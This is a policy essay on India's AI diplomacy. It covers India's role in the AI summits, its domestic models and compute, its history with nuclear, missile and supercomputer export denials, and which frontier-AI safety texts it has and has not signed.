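# India's AI diplomacy: development claims and engagement with frontier AI safety

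## India's place in AI and the two roles in question

India's AI diplomacy is its government's effort to shape how states share and regulate artificial intelligence. Since 2023 India has taken part in a series of international AI summits, co-chairing one and hosting the next, and its officials have argued throughout that developing countries need access to the technology and a say in its rules. Britain called the first summit because it worried that people would misuse the most capable AI systems, for instance to make chemical or biological weapons, and that humans would lose control of them. Any wide agreement to limit such systems would need the consent, or at least the tolerance, of many countries that do not build them and may suspect the countries that do of protecting their lead. India might help persuade those countries to agree, or it might give them better reasons to refuse.

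There have been four AI summits. India took part in the first two, at Bletchley Park in Britain on 1–2 November 2023 and in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024. Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the third with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, in Paris on 10–11 February 2025. India hosted the fourth, a five-day event in New Delhi that opened on 16 February 2026 (Hüseynzadə, 2026, *ChatGPT has 100 million weekly active users in India*). India was the first country in the Global South, the usual diplomatic name for developing countries as a group, to host one.

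### Four terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The strongest model from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, is an example. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a light and cheap model, is not a frontier model, however recent it is. Because the definition is relative, a country in India's position can improve its models every year and still get no closer to the frontier.

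Restraint is any agreed limit or duty on developing, releasing or supplying frontier AI, from mandatory testing to a complete halt. A mild example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 technology companies signed in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks that identify intolerable risks, and to halt development of a model that would pose them. IDSA, a New Delhi defence think tank, points out in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* that the promise is voluntary, so nobody can punish a company for breaking it. When a government stops its firms from selling chips to another country without any agreement, that is technology denial rather than restraint, though the two may look much the same to the country on the receiving end.

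The development claim is that poorer countries have a right to AI, or to lighter duties, because they need AI for their development. India's AI Governance Guidelines, for example, aim to "ensure that AI is not concentrated in a handful of firms or geographies", a line quoted by the Indian foreign-policy scholar Constantino Xavier in *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*. That aim concerns access. Lighter duties are a separate demand, since a country can often get more access without anyone weakening a safety rule.

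The containment objection is that restraint keeps countries that are behind in AI from catching up, whether or not that is the intent. Xavier reads the guidelines as a sign of a similar concern in New Delhi, that others are using new technologies to freeze the geopolitical order and deny rising powers room to grow. This is his account of official thinking, not an official's own statement, and it is more about technology in general than safety rules. But a similar suspicion appears in writing on chip controls. Palit and Kaur (2026), in *India’s Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions*, a study from the National University of Singapore, state flatly that the United States restricts exports of GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, to maintain its dominance. A government that believes this about chip controls will probably suspect the same motive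 behind a testing treaty.

The two versions of the objection need different replies. Better terms can answer the complaint that an agreement would leave trailing countries worse off, since a country that gets chips, models or training by joining may no longer lose out. It is harder to answer the complaint that the agreement was designed to hold those countries back, because a suspicious government can see the offer itself as a way to get it to sign. A government can also make the development claim without raising either version of the objection. It can, for example, ask for cheap access to models and also ask that somebody test them first.

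### What India has and what it rents

AI is widely used in India. In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) counted more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users there, making India its second-largest market after the United States. By November India had become the largest, according to an interview with Prabhjeet Singh, OpenAI's head for India, covered in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). Singh said the audience had doubled since January but gave no figure for either date, so outsiders cannot calculate the current total. India also has more students on ChatGPT than any other country, according to Dhruvaraj's *India is OpenAI’s biggest student market globally* (2026).

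A market this large should give India some leverage over the companies that serve it, and Xavier counts the market among the country's main assets. The amount of leverage is hard to judge because Singh gave no number for paying users and described turning users into subscribers as the challenge. If most Indians stay on the free version, OpenAI would lose less revenue by leaving than the ranking suggests.

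Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Bengaluru language-model company Sarvam, takes the ranking as bad news. He told a technology conference in November that "we are exporting data and importing intelligence", much as colonial India exported cotton and imported cloth. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported the speech alongside a wider worry that the United States and China will use AI as a bargaining chip and hold back development elsewhere. Raghavan has Indian models to sell, which is a reason to discount his view a little, but the wider worry does not depend on it.

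Engineering talent is India's other obvious strength. Xavier describes a rapidly growing class of engineers who already work throughout global industry and research. India has difficulty keeping the best of them and giving them research to do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, argued that India had concentrated on computing hardware and, to some extent, on Indian-language models, while neglecting data, talent and research. Palit and Kaur put the country's research and development spending at 0.6% of GDP. They also warn that models such as China's DeepSeek could take over the low-cost service work on which India's information technology industry grew, so the workforce that makes India look strong in AI could also lose a good deal from it.

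India relies heavily on imported GPUs for compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. At the New Delhi summit, for example, G42, a technology group owned by the Emirati state, agreed with a university in Abu Dhabi and the American firm Cerebras to build a national-scale supercomputer in India. The project uses Emirati money and American chips, but Indian rules will govern the machine and keep its data in the country. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, treats this as a realistic form of sovereignty for a middle power, since almost every country depends on American or Chinese firms somewhere in the supply chain. If Joshi is right, most of the countries India might speak for share its dependence.

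The frontier models are foreign too. The best measure of domestic work is Sarvam 105B, which the company trained from scratch in India with subsidised compute from the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, and then released for anyone to download. In April 2026 an independent testing firm gave it 18 points on a composite index of ability, as Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) records. That was a large step up from 8 for Sarvam's previous model, which the company had adapted from a French one. But other downloadable models of about the same size did better:

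| Model | Developer's country | Index score, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | United States | 33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | France | 27 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China | 23 |
| Sarvam 105B | India | 18 |

Sarvam's model scored slightly higher than GLM-4.5-Air on tasks where a model acts as an agent, but on a hard test of coding and terminal use it scored 1.5% to GLM-4.5-Air's 20.5%. None of the models in the table was at the frontier, so Sarvam trailed the leaders by more than these gaps.

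Sarvam released an upgrade on 22 November. It averages 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, against 74.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 66.3 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, according to figures Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. Sarvam places the model in the light, low-cost class. So a leading Indian developer can now compete among cheap models, which is useful for a country that wants AI in many languages at low prices, but it remains well short of the frontier. The gap can't yet be quantified, because Artificial Analysis has since moved to a new version of its index, and its *Sarvam* page showed no score on that version in late November.

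The domestic field is also thin. Indian start-ups building AI for Indian languages raised $399 million in 2026, of which $345 million went to Sarvam, according to Das (2026), *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*. Sarvam has also begun to sell access to other developers' models, several of them Chinese, which started a debate in India about whether a company with public support should do so. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, think the debate misses the government's larger mistake of picking champions without building an industry around them.

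Different kinds of restraint would therefore affect India very differently. A duty to test the most capable models before release would fall on American and Chinese companies and, for now, would hardly affect Indian ones, while Indian users might well benefit. Limits on supplying chips or models across borders would hurt India immediately. This balance could change if Sarvam builds the trillion-parameter model it plans, which would be roughly ten times the size of its current one and have uses that include cybersecurity and work on biomolecules. Those uses are close to the misuse that worried the organisers at Bletchley, so India would have duties of its own to consider.

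### How to tell a bridge from an amplifier

A bridge is a state that persuades reluctant countries to accept restraint by getting their concerns into the terms. An amplifier spreads the containment objection and so makes restraint harder to agree. Both definitions depend on a state's effect on other countries, so signing every safety text does not make a government a bridge if it persuades nobody. Similarly, a government that complains in private and blocks nothing is not much of an amplifier.

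India may be neither a bridge nor an amplifier. It could keep its options open and bargain for its own access, taking chips from one partner and models from another while committing itself to as little as possible. Xavier already describes India's simultaneous membership of rival groupings as a hedging strategy. He sketches three futures for the country, in which it leads alongside other democracies, stays flexible between the blocs, or sides with China and Russia. The second future resembles the bargaining role described here. The other two do not correspond to bridge and amplifier because they classify India by its partners, and a state can align with democracies while telling everyone that safety rules are a trap.

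An observer would expect to see roughly this:

| | Bridge | Amplifier | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | Texts that put duties on frontier developers, even at some cost to itself | Texts on access; avoids those with duties or strips the duties out | Mild texts of every sort |
| Says | Names the dangers, and the terms on which poorer countries should accept limits | Limits exist to hold latecomers down | Different things to different audiences |
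| Funds | Its own testing, and help for others to test | Models and compute, with little for testing | Models and compute, plus enough testing to keep its seat |
| Joins | Safety bodies, bringing other developing countries along | Groups that reject outside limits | Whichever groups offer chips, capital or models |
| Persuades others to | Sign once the terms have improved | Hold back, and repeat the objection | Do little, since the bargain is for itself |

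Some of these signs are much more telling than others. Spending on compute fits all three columns, since any government in India's place would want more of it. Paying to help a smaller country test foreign models fits only the first column well. Changes to an agreement's text also need careful interpretation. If India gets an agreement reworded and twenty more countries sign, that is bridging as long as the duty on frontier developers survives, but not if they signed because the duty was removed, since the agreement would then restrain nobody. A similar problem arose at the Seoul summit, where the organisers added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. IDSA calls it a fair criticism that this diluted the focus on safety, though a broader agenda may also give poorer countries a reason to attend.

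A state also cannot act as a bridge if there is no global agreement to bring others into. Xavier sees no realistic prospect of binding global treaties on AI, and notes that India, which used to complain of being excluded from negotiations where others wrote the rules, now finds no such negotiations to join. He adds that a private bargain between the United States and China would be New Delhi's worst nightmare. India's response to such a bargain would help show which role it was playing. A state acting as a bridge would object to the exclusion and then seek terms on which others could join, an amplifier would treat the exclusion as proof of the containment objection, and a hedging state would ask what each side would offer for its cooperation.

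India could also plausibly help build restraint in a smaller group of countries while obstructing it at the United Nations. Xavier calls India a reluctant participant in technology governance at the UN, and at times an active opponent, but it has been keen to found smaller groups of its own, such as the International Solar Alliance.

Statements alone cannot show which of the three columns India belongs in, because the same statement often fits all three. According to IDSA's summary, Modi called in Paris for global cooperation on standards that would reduce risks and for fair access to AI, particularly for the Global South. A bridge would say this as an opening offer, a hedging state would say it to set out its terms, and an amplifier could say it before refusing any standard that came without access. Speeches also commit a government to little, and Indian officials address voters, investors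 and foreign partners at the same time.

Other evidence takes more effort to produce and so reveals more. India's history with suppliers who refused it nuclear, missile and computing technology can show where its suspicions come from and what terms once eased them, but not whether AI will follow the same course. Signatures and votes show what India will endorse, though most of the texts so far are not binding. A summit host has some control over the agenda, so its choices are informative, but it also has to satisfy its guests. Official arguments are only words, but a position that officials repeat to unfriendly audiences deserves more weight than one they keep for home. Budgets and testing institutions show what the government will fund, and its choice of partners shows whose conditions it will accept. The strongest evidence would be a reluctant government changing its mind because of India.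 This will also be the scarcest evidence, because such persuasion mostly happens in private and a country that signs after talking to India might have signed anyway.

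## Nuclear, missile and supercomputer denials, and how India got past them

From 1974 until 2008, most of the world's nuclear exporters would not sell India reactors or fuel. In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States also tried to keep India from getting fast computers and rocket technology. India eventually built or bought most of these things, and it now belongs to three of the four main groups of states that coordinate such refusals. The record only partly supports the idea that Indian wariness about AI rules comes from those years, in part because the suppliers later changed their rules to let India in.

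### A treaty with a date in it

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, divides countries into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1969). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Under Article I, they promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). They also promise to negotiate towards disarmament, but with no deadline. Every other country that joins gives up nuclear weapons for good and opens all its nuclear material to international inspectors.

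No country can now meet the NPT's 1967 condition. India, which tested in 1974 and went on to build an arsenal, still counts in law as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it could join only by dismantling that arsenal. Changing the date would take an amendment, which any of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states can block. The NPT disadvantages latecomers by definition, whereas many other international rules do so only in effect. A duty triggered by an AI model's abilities, or by the compute used to train it, would not have this feature, because any developer could reach the threshold and would then have the same obligations as the others.

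Jaswant Singh, who advised India's prime minister on defence and foreign affairs, gave the standard Indian account of the refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), an article for the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. His account begins with China, which attacked India across the Himalayan border in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 1964. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri then began tentatively looking into an underground nuclear explosion. In 1965 India called for a treaty that would bind all countries alike. Shastri's successor, Indira Gandhi, asked other powers to guarantee India's security, but none did. In 1968 India decided not to sign the treaty on offer.

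India refused the treaty partly over fairness and partly because of China. The two reasons are hard to separate, since a treaty that treated every country alike would also have disarmed China. India turned the treaty down six years before its first nuclear test, so the cut-off date closed off an option India wanted to keep rather than taking away a status it already had.

India argued against the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades but won over very few governments. Almost every other country joined, and of the states with serious nuclear programmes, only India, Israel and Pakistan never signed. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. The following year India blocked agreement in Geneva on a treaty banning all nuclear tests, so the test ban's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Only Bhutan and Libya voted with India.

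The test ban treaty has never come into force because its drafters required 44 particular countries, including India, to ratify it first, and several have not. Singh complained that this clause was coercive, a late addition meant to press India into signing. In practice, it gave India a veto, which let it obstruct the treaty in a way its loud objections had not.

### What the suppliers refused

India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the heavy water, both for peaceful use (Goswami, *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, 2026). Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the first of the supplier regimes that matter here, which are groups of exporting states that coordinate what they will sell and to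 whom. In 1992 the group made sales conditional on inspectors having access to all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. India refused because some of its facilities served its weapons programme.

Indian accounts of discrimination tend to give little space to the suppliers' own grievance, which was that they had sold equipment for one purpose and India had used it for another. India replied that its agreement with Canada did not rule out peaceful explosions, a reading Canada rejected.

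Cut off from most nuclear trade, India taught itself to enrich uranium, make heavy water, design reactors and fabricate fuel. Goswami, an analyst at the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, considers this a success, but it took decades and used money India could have spent on other development. He also credits help from Russia, though he mistakenly says it was at times outside the Suppliers Group, of which the Soviet Union was a founding member. Moscow helped India by interpreting the group's rules generously. It agreed in 1988 to build two reactors at Kudankulam, in the far south, and later held that the 1992 condition did not apply to the older contract.

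Self-reliance got India past the denial of technology, but the country had too little uranium of its own and still needed foreign suppliers. By 2008, its reactors were running at roughly half their capacity for lack of fuel.

The supercomputer case is better known in India but usually oversimplified. The United States did sell India a Cray, though a less powerful model than the one it had requested. In the mid-1980s the Indian government asked to buy a Cray X-MP/24, a two-processor American supercomputer, to forecast the monsoon. American officials refused because they worried that scientists would use it to design nuclear weapons or missiles. In 1987 they offered the single-processor X-MP/14 instead, with conditions on its use. India accepted and installed it in Delhi.

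India then set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in 1988 to build its own supercomputer, and the centre unveiled the PARAM 8000 in 1991. Its engineers could not make a very fast processor, so they linked many ordinary ones to work in parallel. They used transputers, chips that anyone could buy from the British firm Inmos, so PARAM was an achievement of Indian design that still depended on a foreign component. Goswami places the American curbs in the 1990s and, in his case study, ties them to the 1998 nuclear tests. This leaves out the earlier refusal that led India to build PARAM.

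The most natural comparison with AI fails because the United States withheld a finished supercomputer in the 1980s but left the chips on sale, whereas current controls apply to the chips themselves. An Indian team that tried to repeat the PARAM approach with GPUs would need the parts it could not get.

The rocket engines took far longer. A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which must be kept extremely cold, and lifts heavy satellites more efficiently than older types. In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) contracted to buy these engines, and the know-how to make them, from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos. The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven Western-aligned supplier countries had started in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles. In May 1992 the United States imposed two-year sanctions on both organisations.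 Russia gave way in 1993 and renegotiated the contract to supply finished engines without the know-how.

Indian engineers pointed out that cryogenic fuel is a poor choice for a missile because crews cannot keep it in the rocket ready for launch. American and European firms had also bid for the contract and lost. Many people in India concluded that the United States was protecting its launch business and calling it non-proliferation. This episode gives more support than the nuclear one to the version of the containment objection that alleges intent. The American side answered that the regime covered all large rocket technology because much of the expertise carries over to missiles.

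ISRO flew its new launcher with Russian engines from 2001. A launch with an Indian cryogenic stage failed in 2010, and another succeeded in January 2014, almost 23 years after the original contract. The PARAM supercomputer had taken about three years. Indian engineers were probably as able in rocketry as in computing, and PARAM took less time mostly because they could buy in more of the work.

### The 1998 tests and "nuclear apartheid"

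India tested five more nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan tested its own at the end of the month. The United States, Japan and others imposed sanctions. Singh published his defence of India's tests that autumn, and it remains the fullest argument by a senior Indian figure that rules on dangerous technology discriminate.

He argues that the five recognised powers rely on nuclear weapons for their own security, so they cannot consistently deny that such weapons would make India safer. In his view, the NPT's members made the five powers' arsenals permanent and legitimate when they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. He says that most of the world had the protection of a nuclear power, with Africa and southern Asia the main exceptions, and calls these different standards "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". He also accuses the recognised powers of breaking their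 own rules, saying that China helped Pakistan towards a bomb and the United States ignored it. India, he argues, therefore bore the burdens of a system that did not even keep nuclear weapons out of its neighbourhood.

The charge of uneven enforcement is the strongest part of the case, because it would hold even for a reader who thought the NPT's two classes were justified. The claim that India had no choice is weaker, since China had been a nuclear power for 34 years by then and India had lived with an untested deterrent for most of that time. Singh was also an interested party, writing for an American audience a few months into sanctions. He denies that domestic politics played any role. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* partly supports him, finding a consensus well beyond the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party and judging that another government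 might have tested sooner or later. But it also finds a widespread public desire for international recognition, which is a different motive from security.

Singh offers more in the article than its title suggests. India would stop testing and was willing to make that promise legally binding. It would also join talks on a treaty to end the production of material for bombs, provided the treaty was universal and verifiable. One of his section headings is "Join the club". Singh uses the article both to attack the system as unjust and to open negotiations for a better place in it.

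Strobe Talbott, the US deputy secretary of state, met Singh repeatedly over the next two years to negotiate. In the opening chapter of his memoir of the talks, hosted by Brookings (2016), he calls the process an engagement and notes that the word can mean a pledge or a clash of armies. India never signed the test ban, but the United States lifted most of its sanctions in September 2001, when it wanted help in the region after the attacks on New York and Washington.

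### How the suppliers let India in

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh outlined a bargain in July 2005. The United States would change its law and ask the Suppliers Group to change its rules so that India could buy reactors and fuel. In return, India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and open the civilian ones to international inspectors. It would also keep its moratorium on testing, tighten its export controls, and not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that did not already have it.

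Under its 2006 separation plan, India put 14 of the 22 reactors it had built or was building on the civilian list. The other eight stayed closed to inspectors, and India could keep making material for weapons.

The nuclear agreement with the United States nearly brought down the Indian government. India had sought an end to its isolation for thirty years, but a large part of its parliament distrusted the terms. The left-wing parties that kept the government in power withdrew their support in July 2008 because they thought the agreement would tie India to American foreign policy, and the opposition Bharatiya Janata Party objected that it would deter further nuclear tests. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh survived the vote of confidence that followed.

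The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which then had 45 member countries, decides by consensus. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest because they wanted trade to stop automatically if India tested again. On 5 September 2008 India's foreign minister publicly restated the country's moratorium on nuclear testing, and the next day the group exempted India from its rule that inspectors must have access to all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. The waiver recorded India's promises but did not include the automatic cut-off. It also did not make India a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, because the treaty's deadline for qualifying did not change.

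Goswami is partly right to describe the 2008 agreement as the suppliers more or less admitting defeat, because they had failed to stop India building a bomb and their denial looked pointless. But India also needed good conduct and American strategic interest to get the denial lifted, since Pakistan had built a bomb too and the group gave it no waiver. India had not sold its nuclear technology to others, whereas the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. India was also a large market, and the Bush administration wanted a strong partner in Asia as China rose.

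Membership of the supplier regimes came next:

| Supplier regime | What it controls | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles, rockets, drones and their parts | Joined June 2016 | Outside |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, including electronics and software | Joined December 2017 | Outside |
| Australia Group | Materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | Joined January 2018 | Outside |
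| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear material, equipment and technology | Applied May 2016, still outside | Member |

India's success in joining these regimes has depended mostly on whether China has a vote. It joined every regime in which China has none and failed to join the one in which China does, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. When the group met in Seoul in June 2016, China insisted that a new member must first have signed the NPT. Several smaller countries also wanted general criteria for admitting non-signatories before they would consider India. Pakistan, which had applied a week after India, welcomed that position. Italy had also held up India's entry to the missile regime in 2015, during a dispute unrelated to weapons over two Italian marines accused of killing Indian fishermen.

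Since 2017 India has therefore been one of the suppliers that decide what others may buy. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers some of the electronics and software that AI depends on. Goswami notes that it works by consensus, so any member can block a change to its lists. India worked hard to join in running these controls, so its government probably did not see all of them as an instrument of domination.

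### Self-reliance or an exception

An Indian official could conclude from this history that technology controls discriminate against countries like India and that the way to beat them is to build the technology at home. Or the official could conclude that a capable country that behaves well can win an exception and eventually help write the rules.

Goswami makes the best case for self-reliance. He sorts denials by how tightly suppliers control the technology and how well they cooperate, and sorts the target countries by research capacity and access to other partners. Suppliers controlled nuclear technology tightly and coordinated well, so India advanced slowly. American controls on supercomputers had less support from other suppliers, and India got around them sooner. In space, India had both capable engineers and Russian help, and eventually sold cheap satellite launches abroad. He concludes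 that denial can make a scientifically strong country better off in the long run.

This may not be a general law. Goswami's categories fit the Indian cases well, but he chose the cases knowing how they ended. He writes, for example, that ISRO's spending roughly followed his recommended split of 60% on domestic research and 40% on other sources, though he says elsewhere that those figures are only suggestive. India may also have caught up despite denial rather than because of it, and nobody can say what its space programme would have achieved with the know-how it paid for in 1991.

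Supercomputing is the example closest to AI, and the awkward one. Goswami reports that the National Supercomputing Mission, begun in 2015, has installed 37 machines with a combined speed of about 40 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), and that around half their content was made in India. He concedes that the country still has a long way to go. Three decades after PARAM, self-reliance had given India useful computers and a skilled workforce, but the country remained far behind the United States. El Capitan, the fastest American machine at the end of 2024, was more than forty times as fast as all 37 Indian machines together.

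The case for seeking an exception rests on the years after 2005, when India let inspectors into most of its reactors, passed stricter export laws and made promises about nuclear testing. It had refused for decades to do such things under a treaty that treated it as a lesser state. India seems to have objected to inferior status and to the loss of its weapons option more than to inspection itself. If that carries over to AI, Indian officials might accept outside testing of commercial models, provided the same tests applied to American and Chinese models and the rules exempted military systems. That exemption would be a serious concern for anyone worried about dangerous AI, as the eight reactors India kept closed to inspectors were for some governments.

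India had called for universal and non-discriminatory disarmament for decades, and Singh invoked the 113 countries of the Non-Aligned Movement in support of this position, but the 2008 waiver helped only India. South Africa had dismantled its bombs and joined the NPT in 1991 to obtain the sort of nuclear trade that India now received while keeping its weapons. Goswami also notes that India made little effort to form a coalition with other countries under similar restrictions, though his own framework recommends one, and that working alone made its task harder. India spoke for the excluded countries and then bargained for itself, which is closer to hedging than to acting as a bridge.

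The exception was also less secure than it looked. In January 2025 the United States issued rules on exporting AI chips that left India out of the most trusted tier, although India had by then belonged to three supplier regimes for seven years. The United States withdrew the rules that May.

### Who connects this history with AI

If the attitude comes from the earlier denials, Indian officials might be expected to mention them. Goswami does, but he is a think tank analyst, and his main subject is what will happen to China. In February 2026, he compared American controls on China's chips and AI with the denial of nuclear, space and supercomputer technology to India, and predicted that China would follow India's path faster.

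His colleagues make a related point but do not mention the earlier denials. The Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026), published in April, says India does not gain from a world where chip access depends on "the policy mood of the US administration". During the New Delhi summit, the foreign-policy scholar Harsh Pant wrote in *The Great AI Race* (2026) that AI has moved to the centre of strategic competition, as nuclear technology did in the Cold War. He is describing rivalry between great powers, however, and does not discuss how India itself was treated.

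S. Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, has more occasion than any other minister to use this history, and he has mentioned nuclear technology and AI together at least twice. In October 2024 he said that "AI will be as dangerous for the world as nuclear bombs once were", as reported in NDTV's *AI Can Be As Dangerous For World As Nuclear Weapons*. That remark was about AI's danger, which if anything is an argument for restraint. Two years later he said that AI was hard to compare with nuclear technology because it has so many uses and will affect so many people. Cobrapost's *Mother Of All Technologies* (2026) summarises those remarks, in which he also called for regulation, guardrails and more inclusive development.

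S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, made the clearest official use of the old vocabulary. In September 2026 he proposed a strategy of "mutually assured disruption" against technology denial, according to IANS's *India needs ‘mutually assured disruption’ strategy to counter tech denial* (2026). The phrase plays on the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction, but IANS's account of the speech doesn't mention Cray computers, rocket engines or the Suppliers Group. Krishnan said that it would be unrealistic for India to make every component itself, and that it should hold enough important positions in global supply chains that cutting it off would be too damaging for anyone to do.

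He had a much more recent example. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to stop giving foreigners access to its newest model, Fable 5. The ban lasted 19 days. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) described the debate it set off in India about a state fund of $5 billion a year and greater use of open-source models. The government began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control, according to *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar). It also sought reassurance from Washington. *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) reported that by late June New Delhi was saying the US had pledged continued access. "We can't have abrupt cut-offs," Krishnan said in remarks carried by *US-India AI Technology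 Approvals and Security Talks* (2026).

India responded much as it had in the past, by pursuing self-reliance while also asking for special assurance. It seems to have carried this approach over from earlier denials, but almost any government would do the same if a supplier cut off something its companies were paying for. The order covered foreigners in general, so India could not complain that it had been singled out, as it could in 1992.

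In July Japan agreed to let Indian researchers use one of its supercomputers in exchange for help with its shortage of software engineers. The Pioneer's column on the aftermath, *The supercomputer India borrowed from Japan*, discusses the American cut-off, foreign supercomputers and Indian dependence at length without mentioning Cray or PARAM, a small sign of how far the old cases have faded from discussion. The column argues, as Krishnan later did, that India should make itself too useful to exclude. On 3 December Jaishankar similarly called both national capabilities and trusted partnerships crucial, in Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026).

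In these examples, a think-tank analyst draws the connection explicitly, while officials speak of denial and dependence without citing the precedents. Officials may still make the link elsewhere, since this is only a handful of speeches, known mostly through short news reports that may have left out a historical aside. Those who spent their early careers under sanctions may also be influenced by that experience without mentioning it. Xavier's account of New Delhi's fear of a frozen world order is consistent with that.

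But the history alone cannot establish that India inherited its worry about access from past denials, because its dependence on foreign chips and models is reason enough to worry. The United Arab Emirates also pays for its own AI models, and it has no comparable past. Better evidence would be a case where India's history and its present interests gave it reasons to act differently. For example, distrust of the countries proposing an AI agreement might lead India to refuse it, even if the agreement offered equal duties and guaranteed access to chips.

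The old cases are also a poor guide to how a new denial would go. Goswami expected AI controls to leak more than nuclear ones, because AI is largely software and methods, and because nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for download. That is true of downloadable models, but four months after he wrote, the US government showed that it could almost immediately withdraw a model running on an American company's own computers. A delay would also matter more with AI. India waited 34 years after its first nuclear test for the suppliers' waiver, and the reactors it wanted in 1974 were still worth having in 2008. An AI model that arrived even two years late would be well behind the frontier.

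## Which AI safety texts India has signed and which it has not

India has signed only some of the international texts on frontier AI safety, even though they are not legally binding and signing commits it to little. By contrast, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the test ban, which India stayed out of, would have bound it. India joined a declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023 and a ministers' statement in Seoul in 2024, and in both it accepted that the most capable models could do grave harm. It did not sign either of two more demanding texts that governments published in the autumn of 2026, although Kenya, South Africa, Bahrain and Sierra Leone each signed at least one. India has also taken positions on AI in weapons at the United Nations, where its opposition has softened since 2023.

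### The Bletchley Declaration

India was one of 28 countries that, along with the European Union, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The others included China, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list of "countries represented", so a country's name there means that it sent a delegation that accepted the text, not that it signed in the ordinary sense.

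The countries warned that people might deliberately misuse frontier models, and that the models might escape control because they did not do what humans intended. They were particularly worried about areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed that companies building unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them.

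Governments committed themselves to far less. Each would develop its own policies on risk, which could differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Countries would also consider the value of proportionate rules that favour innovation. India could meet these terms without passing a law. The loose terms probably helped get both the United States and China to sign.

On development, the countries welcomed policies that could help poorer states build AI capacity and "address the development gap", but they promised no money, chips or models. They also arranged no bargain between development and safety, since they did not tie a country's safety duties to its income or its access to AI to accepting limits. But India accepted the argument about catastrophic risk at the outset, alongside a mild version of the development claim and without any exemption for itself.

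A smaller group met on the summit's second day to discuss testing. It consisted of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union, along with ten companies, among them OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants agreed that models need testing both before and after release. They also agreed that governments would increasingly ensure that outsiders evaluated models built in their countries, and would share the results, where safe, with other countries where those models were deployed. India was not in the group, but as a large market it stood to receive results from tests it had not helped to design.

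The participants wrote of working with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Alignment with the United States and its allies fits the list better than capability does, since Australia and Singapore were included and India was not, though none of the three had a frontier developer. The members said they would look to bring in more countries and to help developing ones build testing capacity, but India was still outside the group six months later.

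### Seoul and the declaration India did not sign

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, India signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, not the Seoul Declaration, which accounts of its record often say it signed. Leaders from only ten countries and the European Union agreed the Declaration and its annex on safety science, the Seoul Statement of Intent, on 21 May. Ministers from 27 countries, including India, and the European Union agreed the Ministerial Statement the next day. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts under a title that names only the Declaration, which invites the mistake.

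It is unclear whether the hosts, South Korea and Britain, invited India to the leaders' session. The ten countries there were the same ten that had discussed testing at Bletchley, which suggests that the hosts reused the earlier guest list. An Indian refusal seems less likely, because India agreed to stronger language on risk the next day.

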